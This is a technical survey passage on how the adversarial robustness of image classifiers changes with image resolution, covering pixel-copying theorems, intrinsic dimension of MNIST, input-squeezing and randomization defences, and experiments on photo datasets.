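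The attack could change each pixel by at most 0.0008. Without PGD training, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient on test images grew in proportion to the side length, as the theorem predicts for untrained networks, and the attack changed the label of a larger share of images. Accuracy on clean images was the same at all four sizes. Stronger PGD training first weakened the dependence on size and then removed it. Clean accuracy barely changed until the dependence had nearly gone, then began to fall. For any given clean accuracy, PGD-trained networks were about equally vulnerable at every size, as though they had first shrunk the images back to 32 by 32.

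Two features of the experiment limit what can be concluded from it about MNIST. Its perturbation budget of 0.0008 is less than a hundredth of the 0.1 common on MNIST, and a first-order approximation may fail over the larger distance. All the networks also used batch normalisation, which may contribute to the trend but cannot be the whole cause, since Galloway and colleagues saw the same trend without it.

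On the training images, by contrast, the gradients shrank as training went on and stopped depending on image size, even without PGD. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks tend to return to their initial gradients away from the training points.

### How many directions do digits use?

If networks keep their initial properties wherever they have no data, it matters how much of pixel space the digits leave empty. Handwriting varies in ways such as slant, stroke width and loop size, but most ways of changing 784 pixels do not produce another plausible digit. Haldar and colleagues used three methods to estimate MNIST's intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the data vary locally.

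| Method | All digits | Digit 1 | Digit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local principal component analysis | 38 | 8 | 32 |
| Maximum likelihood | 13.4 | 9.7 | 15.7 |
| Two nearest neighbours | 14.9 | 13.0 | 16.6 |

Local principal component analysis counts the directions that hold most of the variance among nearby images. The other two methods infer the dimension from distances between neighbours. For example, an image's second-nearest neighbour is barely farther away than its nearest when the data has many dimensions. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, warn that the two-nearest-neighbour method underestimates the dimension unless the number of samples grows exponentially with it, so 14.9 is best read as a minimum.

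Fitting a single flat subspace to the whole dataset is a cruder measure and gives larger numbers. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) did this in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* and needed 86 directions to capture 90% of the variance and 153 to capture 95%. By either measure, digits vary little in most of the 784 directions. Copying each pixel into a 2 by 2 block adds 2,352 directions with no variation at all, because the four copies are always equal.

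### What training leaves unchanged

Gradient descent changes the first-layer weights of a fully connected network only by adding multiples of training images. If every training image lies in a subspace, so does every update. Any part of the weights at right angles to that subspace keeps its random initial value however long training lasts. On enlarged digits, the four weights of a block receive identical updates, so their initial differences remain after training. These differences have no effect on clean digits, but an attacker can exploit them.

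(This holds exactly only for a fully connected first layer. A convolutional filter slides over the image and meets the blocks at several alignments, so training can reach all its weights.)

Melamed and colleagues turned this into theorems about networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU units, in which only the first layer is trained. Let g be the number of unused directions and a the share of hidden units that are active on an image. With high probability, the gradient of the output N in the unused directions is at least

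$$\|\nabla_{\perp} N(x)\|_2 \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{a\,g}{2d}}$$

For 56 by 56 digits, g/d is 0.75, and with half of the units active the bound is 0.43. They also prove that a perturbation z in the unused directions changes the label, with

$$\|z\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{8\sqrt2\,N(x)}{a'}\sqrt{\frac{d}{g}}$$

where a′ is the number of active units that favour the other label, divided by m. One direction works for every image in the subspace, and only the distance differs. For the images closest to the decision boundary, N(x) grows no faster than a power of log d, whereas the norm of an enlarged digit grows as √d. The perturbation therefore becomes small compared with the digit.

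The perturbation theorem requires g to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d). At 56 by 56, copying adds 2,352 directions, so the theorem applies only to networks with at most seven hidden units, far fewer than any practical network has. The gradient bound does not have this restriction, which may reflect the method of proof more than a real limit.

If leftover initial weights cause the problem, shrinking them should help. Melamed and colleagues show that it does. The weights can start smaller, or training can include weight decay, which multiplies the leftover part by slightly less than 1 at every step. With a factor of 0.9999, less than 1% remains after 50,000 steps. They tried smaller initial weights on MNIST digits reduced to 32 directions, using a three-layer network and 200 randomly chosen images. Attacks then needed larger perturbations, both when confined to the unused directions and when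 free to use any direction. Attacks confined to the 32 directions were about as easy as before.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that this remedy is impractical in deep networks, because small initial weights in every layer would weaken the signal until training became impossible.

### Do the leftover weights matter after long training?

Haldar and colleagues argue that initial weights are not the main cause. With the usual loss, the trained part of the weights keeps growing once a network classifies all its training data correctly, while the part left over from initialization stays the same size. After long enough training, the leftover part is negligible by comparison, and the network approaches the classifier with the widest margin. They set out to show that unused directions still leave the network vulnerable to attack at that point.

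In their model, the data form K clusters that vary in r directions, with g = d − r directions left over. Each cluster also has a random offset, with standard deviation τ per pixel, which reaches into the leftover directions. The network can use these offsets to tell the clusters apart, so it keeps weights there at convergence. If c is the smaller class's share of the clusters, then perturbations of the following order are enough to change the label:

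| Direction of the perturbation | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm |
|---|---|---|
| Unused directions | r / (c√(Kgτ²)) | r√(2 log 2g) / (cgτ) |
| Directions in which the data vary | √r / (c√(K(2 + τ²))) | (√r + τ√(2 log 2r)) / (c(2 + τ²)) |

The theorem requires that the cluster centres be nearly perpendicular and that the variance τ² of the offsets shrink at least as fast as r/d. If τ² shrinks in proportion to 1/d, as in the paper's simulations, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation needed to fool the network along the unused directions falls towards a nonzero limit as pixels are added. Its ℓ∞ norm falls towards zero, at roughly the rate 1/√d, because the same ℓ2 norm is spread over more pixels.

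Haldar and colleagues found, using simulated data with 100 intrinsic dimensions, that starting from weights a hundred times smaller or adding weight decay improved robustness only slightly. This result fits their model but does not refute Melamed and colleagues, whose data have no offsets in the unused directions.

The model that suits digits depends on how the pixels are added. Copied pixels follow Melamed's model, because all pixels within a block have the same value in any given digit. A constant grey border fits neither model. Every digit has the same border, so there are no offsets, but training still updates the border's weights because each multiplies a pixel value of 0.5. Each weight therefore adds a constant to the neuron's sum, and an attacker can alter that sum by changing any border pixel. With a blank border, the weights would never change in training because they would multiply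 zero.

Later work by the same group, *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024), takes a position between the two. Removing the low-variance directions from the data has not made networks robust in practice, which is hard to reconcile with the dimension-gap explanation. Haldar and colleagues propose that classifiers need some of those directions but learn them slowly. For example, wing length separates most birds from most insects, but a hummingbird's wings may be shorter than a large insect's, so a classifier also needs to use the beak. A network learns the highly variable feature first and soon makes few errors, but its decision boundary is still too close to the data. In simple linear models, the number of training steps needed grows with the square of the ratio between the two features' standard deviations, so a feature that varies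 a tenth as much takes about a hundred times as long to learn.

The theory implies that robustness should keep improving long after the training loss has reached nearly zero. On MNIST, the loss reached that level after about 10 passes through the data, and accuracy under PGD kept rising for the rest of the 1,000 passes. It rose faster with an optimiser that adjusts its steps to the curvature of the loss, and reached about 80% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 without any adversarial training. Networks with batch normalisation did not become more robust. This may be why Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who used batch normalisation in all their networks, found that longer training made networks more vulnerable.

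The 80% is probably much too high. A network trained for so long can become so confident that the gradient of its loss rounds to zero, and PGD needs that gradient to find an attack. The paper also reports about 60% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 after ordinary training, compared with the 47% it quotes for adversarial training. This surprising result needs to be checked with attacks that do not depend on the gradient of the loss.

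Salvatore and colleagues estimated the dimension of the region of images that a network confidently assigns to one class. They started from random noise, adjusted it until the network assigned it to a chosen CIFAR-10 class with over 90% confidence, and repeated this many times. For an ordinary network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of a class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust. This correlation is expected if training leaves most directions uncontrolled, but it is partly a result of the method. Random noise already varies in every direction, so a network that becomes confident after only a slight adjustment will automatically get a high figure.

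### What the explanations predict

The table compares vulnerability that comes from a network's initial weights (Simon-Gabriel and Melamed) with vulnerability that persists after training converges (Haldar and colleagues' dimension-gap theorem).

| Change | If initial weights are the cause | If the cause persists at convergence | Result on digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying pixels to double the side length | change needed per pixel halves | no effect, since classes do not differ within a block | change needed per pixel falls by more than half |
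| Adding a grey border | ℓ2 norm needed stays about the same | ℓ2 norm needed falls, then levels off | ℓ2 norm needed falls, then levels off |
| Adding weight decay | effect of image size disappears | little improvement | effect of image size largely disappears |
| Adversarial training | effect of image size disappears | effect of image size disappears | effect of image size disappears |

The results for copied pixels and weight decay favour initial weights as the explanation. Galloway and colleagues' fully connected networks provide the best test, because training alone cannot change the differences between weights within a block of copied pixels, but weight decay can remove them. However, initial weights do not explain everything. In Shafahi and colleagues' convolutional networks, robustness fell more steeply than √d growth predicts, possibly because each filter covered less of the digit.

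Padding fits the dimension-gap theorem better, but only in the shape of the curve. If τ² shrinks as 1/d, the ℓ2 bound depends on image size through √(d/g). With an intrinsic dimension of 38, that factor is 1.03 for the original digits and cannot fall below 1, so adding a border can lower the bound by at most about 3%. This is unlikely to account for the drop that Haldar and colleagues saw.

Adversarial training should work under either explanation, so its success doesn't show which is correct. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, for small perturbation budgets, it amounts to penalizing the gradient's dual norm, which directly limits the damage. Haldar and colleagues point out that perturbed images vary in all d directions, so none remains unused. They add that data filling so many dimensions take far more examples to sample well. That would help explain why Simon-Gabriel and colleagues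 found much larger gradients on test images than on training images, even after PGD training.

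## Does adding pixels change the best robustness any classifier could reach?

Copying pixels does not change the best possible robustness, as long as the attacker's budget scales with the image size. Shafahi and colleagues prove this for every possible classifier, including those no one could train. So if a network becomes easier to fool when the digits are enlarged, the enlarged digits themselves are not the cause. Several groups have instead shrunk or smoothed images before classification to limit what an attacker can exploit. Most of the gains they reported disappeared once attackers accounted for this step.

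### The theorem and its proof

The universal limit is the highest robust accuracy that any classifier could reach on random digits. Write R₁(ε) for its value on the original MNIST digits at an ℓ2 budget of ε, and R_b(ε) for its value on the enlarged digits of b-MNIST. The theorem is

$$R_b(b\varepsilon) = R_1(\varepsilon)$$

With b = 2, an ℓ2 budget of 3.0 on the 56 by 56 digits is exactly as damaging to the best classifier as a budget of 1.5 on the originals.

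(As printed, the theorem concerns random images from a single class c. That version is empty, because a classifier that answers c to everything never errs on class c. The proof works for a random digit from any of the ten classes.)

The proof turns a classifier for either image size into one for the other. Any classifier g for enlarged digits gives a classifier for small images, which copies each pixel into a b by b block and applies g to the result. If a perturbation of norm ε makes this combined classifier fail, the enlarged copy of that perturbation makes g fail on the enlarged digit. The enlarged copy has norm bε because each squared change appears b² times. The combined classifier therefore fails only where g fails, so R₁(ε) is at least R_b(bε).

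Now start with any classifier f for the original digits. To label a large image, replace each block with its average and give the result to f. An unaltered enlarged digit turns back into the original. A perturbed one turns into the original plus the block averages of the perturbation. If the changes within a block are Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on, then

$$\Big(\frac{1}{b^2}\sum_j \Delta_j\Big)^2 \le \frac{1}{b^2}\sum_j \Delta_j^2$$

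because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. Adding up all the blocks shows that averaging divides the ℓ2 norm by at least b. A perturbation of norm bε on the large image reaches f with a norm of at most ε, so R_b(bε) is at least R₁(ε). Since each limit is at least as high as the other, they are equal.

The table shows what averaging does to three perturbations of a single 2 by 2 block, all with the same ℓ2 norm.

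| Changes to the four pixels | ℓ2 norm before | ℓ2 norm after | Pixels changed before | Pixels changed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 | 1 |
| (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2) | 0.4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Against the averaging classifier, the attacker does best by changing all four copies of a pixel equally, which is no better than attacking the original pixel, so the larger image gives the attacker no advantage. Alternating changes within a block don't work against this classifier, although they can work well against an ordinarily trained network whose weights still differ within a block because of how they were initialized.

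### Other norms

The same proof works for any ℓp norm with p of at least 1, using a scale factor of b^(2/p), because copying multiplies the norm by that factor and averaging divides it by at least that factor.

Shafahi and colleagues remark that an analogous result holds for any p of at least 0. Their averaging argument does not show this for ℓ0, where the budget should grow by a factor of b². In the table's middle row, the attacker changes one pixel of the large image, and averaging turns this into one changed pixel of the small image. The proof would need averaging to cut the number of changed pixels to a quarter, but an attacker allowed 40 changed pixels at 56 by 56 could spread them over 40 blocks and alter 40 pixels of the averaged digit instead of 10.

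The ℓ0 result still holds, but it needs a different argument. Suppose two digits of different classes differ in 100 pixels. An attacker who can change 50 pixels can turn either digit into the same in-between image by copying half of the differing pixels from the other digit. A classifier gives that image only one label, so it must fail on at least one of the two digits. With 49 changes, the attacker cannot reach a shared image. The universal limit depends only on which digits of different classes are close enough to share an in-between image. At 56 by 56, the same two digits differ in 400 pixels, and the attacker needs 200 changes. The limit therefore scales by b² for any budget that corresponds to a whole number of original pixels.

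For p between 0 and 1, the remark is false for some image data. One example uses single-pixel images, black for one class and white for the other. With p = 1/2 and a budget of 0.3, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 never fails. If each image instead has four copies of the pixel, the scaled budget is 16 × 0.3 = 4.8. Switching two of the four pixels is a perturbation of size (1 + 1)² = 4, which is within the budget, so an attacker can reach the same half-white image from either class. Few people measure perturbations with p below 1, so the error has little practical importance.

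### What follows for trained networks

In practice, putting an averaging layer in front of Kaulen and colleagues' best network would preserve its 94.00% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on copies of the digits enlarged to 56 by 56 or 112 by 112 pixels. This is because if the pixels in a block each change by at most 0.3, their average also changes by at most 0.3.

Ordinary training does not find this solution. In the b-MNIST experiment, the networks trained on larger images withstood only perturbations of smaller ℓ2 norm than the 28 by 28 network did. An averaging layer in front of the 28 by 28 network would have doubled the norm it could withstand at 56 by 56 and quadrupled it at 112 by 112. The loss of robustness therefore comes from training, as Shafahi and colleagues also conclude.

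This diagnosis is exact for fully connected networks. Such a network can do the averaging by giving every copy in a block the same weight, equal to the original pixel's weight divided by b². For a given sum, equal weights have the smallest sum of squares, so weight decay favours this solution, which explains why Galloway and colleagues' penalty removed the effect of image size. In the convolutional networks, the fixed filter width may also be part of the cause, because it may prevent them from reproducing the small network.

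The theorem also implies that enlarging images by copying pixels cannot raise the limit on robustness once the budget is adjusted. It does not give the limit's value, which could be close to 100% or much lower at a given budget.

### Pixels that are not copies

Adding a constant border doesn't change the best robustness any classifier could reach at the same perturbation budget, in any norm, because a classifier can crop the border away and cropping never makes a perturbation larger. The decline in robustness that Haldar and colleagues measured on padded digits was therefore also avoidable.

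Interpolation blends neighbouring pixels, which brings digits slightly closer together than copying pixels does. The ℓ2 budget at which the best classifier fails therefore grows by somewhat less than b.

The theorem does not cover pixels that carry new information, but half of its proof still applies. Suppose a 56 by 56 scan shows a digit in real detail, and the 28 by 28 version is its block average. A classifier can average the scan and then use the best low-resolution classifier, so the limit for the detailed scans at a budget of 2ε is at least as high as the limit for the coarse images at ε. Real detail therefore cannot lower the limit when the budget is matched per pixel. It may raise the limit, because the copying construction no longer works when enlarging the coarse image does not recover the scan. For example, a narrow gap in a stroke might distinguish a 3 from an 8 in the scan but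 vanish in the smaller image.

### Squeezing the digits before classification

If training leaves a network sensitive to directions in which digits do not vary, a defender could try removing those directions from the input. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that measuring images in fewer dimensions might increase robustness. But if the attacker alters the full image before the defender reduces its dimensions, the reduction and the network together form a classifier of the full image, so the universal limit still applies. The reduction can at best bring a poorly trained network closer to that limit.

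In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tested two ways to simplify MNIST images. One rounds each pixel to fewer grey levels, down to black and white (1 bit). The other, a median filter, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. They attacked the undefended network on 100 digits with ten attacks, then simplified the altered images and classified them again. Accuracy on clean digits stayed at about 99%.

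He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, gave the attacker full knowledge of the squeezing. They treated the median filter as part of the network and searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that caused an error. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they ran the search on the network without rounding and checked at each step whether the rounded image also caused an error. They repeated this from several random starting points. Their attacks succeeded on every digit in all the cases below.

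| Squeezing step | Accuracy when the attacker is unaware of it | Mean ℓ2 norm needed when the attacker is aware |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 1.38 |
| Rounding to 1 bit | 62.7% | 3.86 |
| 2 by 2 median filter | 48.1% | 1.57 |
| 3 by 3 median filter | 55.3% | 1.29 |
| 5 by 5 median filter | – | 0.61 |

Smoothing gave almost no protection against an informed attacker, and the largest filter more than halved the perturbation the attacker needed. A pen stroke is only a few pixels wide, so a 5 by 5 window often contains more blank paper than ink, and the filter probably erases parts of the digit even without an attack.

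Rounding looks better, but 3.86 is probably an overestimate, because the search by He and colleagues could only find images that still caused an error after rounding by chance. When Schott and colleagues also used gradient-free attacks, rounding slightly lowered the median ℓ2 norm needed to cause an error, so its benefit seems limited to small ℓ∞ changes.

Xu and colleagues compare the network's output probabilities for the original and squeezed images, and reject the image if the two differ too much. This defence caught 98% of adversarial digits from attackers unaware of it, with a false-alarm rate of around 5%. Xu and colleagues did not propose using either reduction alone. They pointed out that an attacker could set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51, making an image that looks uniformly grey to a person but rounds to any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses.

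He et al. evaded a version of this detector on every digit they tried, using perturbations with a mean ℓ2 norm of 4.76. That is about half the norm of a typical digit, though they call the distortion very small. Their result doesn't show how much harder the detector makes an attack.

### Keeping only the main directions of variation

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, reduced the number of dimensions directly. They used principal component analysis to keep only the directions in which the training images vary most, then trained a classifier on the result. A network's first layer could already ignore the other directions, but nothing in ordinary training makes it do so. Bhagoji and colleagues reported that even attackers who knew of the defence needed perturbations up to five times as large, while accuracy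 on unperturbed images typically fell by 0.5 to 2 percentage points.

Carlini and Wagner retested the idea on MNIST in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). They trained 26 fully connected networks that kept between 9 and 784 components. The network that kept 25 was the hardest to fool, requiring perturbations nearly three times as large as those needed to fool the network that kept all 784. Yet almost any undefended convolutional network was more robust and more accurate.

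They also projected each digit onto the leading principal components and turned it back into an image before giving it to a convolutional network. The projection did not make the network more robust. This result fits the leftover-weights explanation, since those weights are mainly a problem in fully connected networks.

### Random resizing

An attacker can plan for a fixed reduction, so *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) proposed resizing each photograph to a random size and padding it at random before classification. Changing the size or padding by even one pixel made many perturbations ineffective, especially those refined over many steps for one exact pixel grid. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the method took second place among the defences in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018).

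An attacker who knows about the randomness can average over it. The attacker draws N random resizings t₁, …, t_N, computes the gradient through each, and moves the image along the mean:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x L(\theta,\, t_i(x),\, y)$$

A perturbation found this way works for most sizes the defender might pick at random. Shafahi and colleagues list random resizing among the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018.

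Later versions have the same weakness. *RAIN* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2020) keeps one random pixel from each 2 by 2 block, shifts the image slightly and enlarges it with a network that restores fine detail. On photographs that the original network had classified correctly, accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack rose from 0% to 52.3%, while accuracy on unattacked images fell to 93.3%. Du and colleagues state that the method withstands attacks that average over the randomness only when the classifier has had adversarial training.

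How a defender shrinks the image also matters. Block averaging guarantees a smaller ℓ2 perturbation, but keeping a fixed pixel from each block does not, because an attacker can put the whole budget on those pixels. On 56 by 56 digits with an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, the perturbation reaching the classifier would then have norm 3.0, compared with at most 1.5 under block averaging.

In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) exploited the scaling step in photograph classifiers, using only the predicted labels. With the same number of queries, attacking the scaling step and network together required smaller perturbations than attacking the network alone. This remained true with four of five defences for the scaling step. The fifth filtered pixels at random, but Gao et al. note that an attacker with full access can easily overcome this by averaging.

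### Combining several resolutions

A newer approach gives the network several resolutions of an image at once, so that a perturbation has to work at all of them. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, found that detectors of unfamiliar images were harder to fool at lower resolution. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, then built a classifier for the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It reduces each 32 by 32 image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, adds noise and small random shifts, and stacks all four versions, including the 32 by 32 one, as one input.

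The classifier also makes a prediction from each of several layers and combines these predictions with a rule called CrossMax. The rule rescales them and, for each class, takes a middle score or one slightly below the top, so that no single layer can decide the outcome. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the classifier kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. It roughly matched the best adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10, even though it had no adversarial training.

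In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained the classifier from its public code and attacked it on 100 images from each dataset. They also tested the original attack on a version of the classifier altered to guarantee that adversarial examples existed. The attack found them only 60% of the time, so they built a stronger one in stages.

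| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + perturbations made with a simple average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaging gradients over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result of this and a separate attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

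Replacing CrossMax with a simple average caused the largest single drop on CIFAR-10. Much of the apparent robustness had come from this combination rule, which hid useful gradients, rather than from the multiple resolutions.

An earlier version of this evaluation reported almost no remaining robustness because of a bug. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that each round of the attack started from the previous round's altered image, so 20 rounds could change a pixel by up to 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the table gives their corrected results.

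Fort also tested a larger version of the classifier and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 within the proper budget. Some successful attacks also appeared to change what people saw. When a lecture audience chose from a short list of classes, most labelled an altered house as a road and an altered sea as a mountain, as the classifier did. Two images are too few to show how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations were interpretable.

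Attackers can also use multiple resolutions. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) averages gradients over seven versions of an image at different scales, producing perturbations that transfer better to models the attacker cannot inspect. Combining models doesn't guarantee much protection either. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested systems that combine several image-processing networks and found that the weakest network limited the robustness of the whole system.

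## Does the pattern hold when the extra pixels carry real detail?

Attackers can fool photograph classifiers that had ordinary training with less change per pixel as the resolution rises, even when the larger images show details that the smaller ones lack. The results for adversarially trained classifiers are mixed. In the largest study, they also became less robust at higher resolution, but in three other sets of experiments, their robustness held steady or improved slightly.

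Experiments on enlarged MNIST digits cannot answer this question, because copied pixels add no information. Real detail does, so it changes the task. It may provide features that are harder to disturb, such as the exact outline of a stroke, but it may also add faint textures that predict the label well and that a tiny perturbation can erase. A classifier could always remove the detail by averaging nearby pixels, but a trained network may not learn to do so.

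### Three datasets at four sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large colour images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, using bilinear interpolation. Even the smallest have 12,288 pixel values, about 16 times as many as an MNIST digit. The largest have 480,000. The images came from three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of seeds from 15 vegetables.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
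- ResynthDB has 17,411 images from ten AI image generators, and the classifier has to name the generator.

The researchers used four kinds of network. MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, pretrained on ImageNet, a large dataset of labelled photographs. The fourth was a small trainable classifier on top of a frozen image encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned pictures from the web. They prepared each kind in four ways: with ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of its input, or denoising of its input. This made 16 networks for each dataset and image size, 192 in all. Each network handled images of only one size.

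The attack followed the gradient in ℓ2 with no effective limit on distance, and stopped as soon as the label changed. For each network, the researchers recorded the MSE within which the attack succeeded on 90% of the images the network had labelled correctly. The table gives this MSE, in millionths, for the most robust of the 16 networks at each size.

| Dataset | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 | Total fall |
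|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 | 15 times |
| Food-30 | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 | 6 times |
| ResynthDB | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.48 | 3.08 | 23 times |

The same trend appeared at other success rates. On Food-30, the MSE fell with each increase in size for all 16 combinations of network and treatment.

The size of the fall is less certain than its direction, because the most robust network changed with image size. On VegSeed, an adversarially trained EfficientNet was most robust at 64 pixels and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at the larger sizes. The ResNet-50's own robustness fell by a factor of less than 6. On ResynthDB, switching networks hid part of the decline. An adversarially trained MobileNet was most robust at 64 pixels, but its robustness fell by a factor of about 340, and by 400 pixels CLIP with JPEG compression was most robust.

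Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that resolution matters most when a classifier relies on weak cues. That fits ResynthDB, since telling image generators apart probably depends on faint traces that a small perturbation can hide. Without an attack, networks for larger images were typically more accurate, so they could still label more images correctly when perturbations were very small.

The training method made more difference than image size. On Food-30, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 400 pixels withstood about four times the MSE that the ordinarily trained one did at 64 pixels.

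### Why MSE and ℓ2 disagree

The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. The table converts the Food-30 results for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 into other measures. Its last row gives the ℓ2 norm the network would need to withstand at each size to be as robust per pixel as it is at size 64.

| Side length | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE (millionths) | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 |
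| Typical change per pixel value | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| ℓ2 norm | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ℓ2 norm for constant MSE | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 12.3 |

MSE is a better guide to robustness here than the ℓ2 norm, as it is for enlarged digits. The side length grew by a factor of 6.25, while the ℓ2 norm needed to fool the network grew by a factor of only 2.6. Judged by the ℓ2 norm alone, the network would seem more robust at the higher resolution. All 16 combinations on Food-30 showed the same pattern, becoming more robust by ℓ2 and less robust by MSE between 64 and 400 pixels.

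In some of the ResynthDB results, networks became easier to fool at higher resolution whether the perturbation is measured by MSE or by ℓ2 norm. The largest images have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest, so the ℓ2 norm falls only if the MSE falls by more than a factor of 39. That happened for seven of the 16 combinations. For the ordinarily trained ResNet-50, for example, the ℓ2 norm dropped from 0.29 to 0.16.

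### How far the training recipe explains the decline

The adversarial training in this study probably became weaker per pixel as the images grew. At every size, the training attack took at most 200 steps of 0.01. If those are ℓ2 lengths, as is usual for this attack, the attack could change an image by at most 2.0. Spread evenly, a change of 2.0 comes to about 0.018 per pixel value in an image 64 pixels a side and 0.003 in one 400 pixels a side.

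A network's protection often ends near its training budget, as it did for the ResNet-50 for 64-pixel Food-30 images, which failed at an ℓ2 norm of about 2.0. The 400-pixel version withstood 5.2, well beyond anything it could have met in training. A budget that grew with the image might have raised that figure further. The study therefore shows that training with a fixed budget did not remove the effect of image size, but leaves open whether a scaled budget would.

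A classifier could average each 4 by 4 block of a 256-pixel image and pass the result to a network trained on 64-pixel images. Averaging cannot increase a perturbation's MSE, so this classifier should withstand an MSE of roughly 316 millionths on Food-30, compared with the 86.5 millionths measured for the network trained at 256 pixels, if the smaller network handles block averages as well as the interpolated images it was trained on. It would lose the clean accuracy that the extra detail provides.

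CLIP resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels before encoding it, so its encoder received 150,528 values whether the original had 64 pixels a side or 400. On Food-30, the MSE needed to fool the ordinarily trained CLIP classifier still fell from 3.99 to 0.61 millionths as the original resolution rose. The number of inputs to the network therefore cannot have caused the drop. One possible cause is that, if the attack alters the image before resizing, a larger image allows finer patterns than a 64-pixel one. Another is that larger photographs contain more detail, since a 64-pixel photograph is blurry when enlarged.

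### The cost of choosing the wrong label

An attacker who wants a particular wrong label has to change the image more than an attacker who will accept any wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured this difference on the most robust networks. The table shows the MSE for a targeted attack, averaged over target labels, divided by the MSE for an untargeted attack.

| Dataset | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
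|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Food-30 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| ResynthDB | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

The extra distortion is modest, since an MSE ratio of 2.6 means about 1.6 times as much change per pixel. For the hardest target label, the MSE ratio was between 3.0 and 6.5. The researchers also tried every pair of true and target labels and found none for which the attack was infeasible in practice.

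It is less clear whether the extra perturbation needed for targeted attacks shrinks as resolution rises. The researchers emphasise that the difference between targeted and untargeted MSE narrowed on all three datasets, but it would narrow even at a constant ratio, because both values fall. The ratio fell steadily only on Food-30. On ResynthDB, it ended higher than it began, which the researchers attribute to numerical error in very small perturbations. They also tuned the step size only for untargeted attacks, so the ratios may be somewhat too high.

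They prove that the extra distortion a targeted attack needs, relative to an untargeted one, shrinks to zero as the number of pixels grows. The theorem assumes that each class is spread thinly through the space of possible images, but their own measurements of image volume contradict this. MNIST does not fit a simple link between this extra distortion and the number of pixels either. On Carlini and Wagner's undefended digit classifier, a targeted attack needed about 1.7 times the MSE of an untargeted one, which is lower than any ratio in the table, although the digits have far fewer pixels.

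### Dogs, churches and the rest of ImageNet

Haldar and colleagues isolated the effect of image size using an easy task, telling dogs from churches. They scaled ImageNet photographs to 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side and trained ResNet-18 networks on each size without any defence. The networks averaged about 99% accuracy over 30 runs. Under ℓ∞ attacks of up to 16/255 (0.063), the networks trained on larger images lost accuracy at smaller perturbations.

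The largest images had 25 times as many pixel values as the smallest, but the estimated intrinsic dimension was almost the same. One method gave 12 at every size, and the estimate from another rose only from 28.9 to 31.3. Haldar and colleagues interpret this as support for their view that a wider gap between the number of pixel values and the intrinsic dimension makes networks vulnerable. However, these estimates are poor at detecting new detail because they are based on differences between whole images. Those differences come mostly from coarse features, such as where the dog is, so fine texture has little effect on the estimates.

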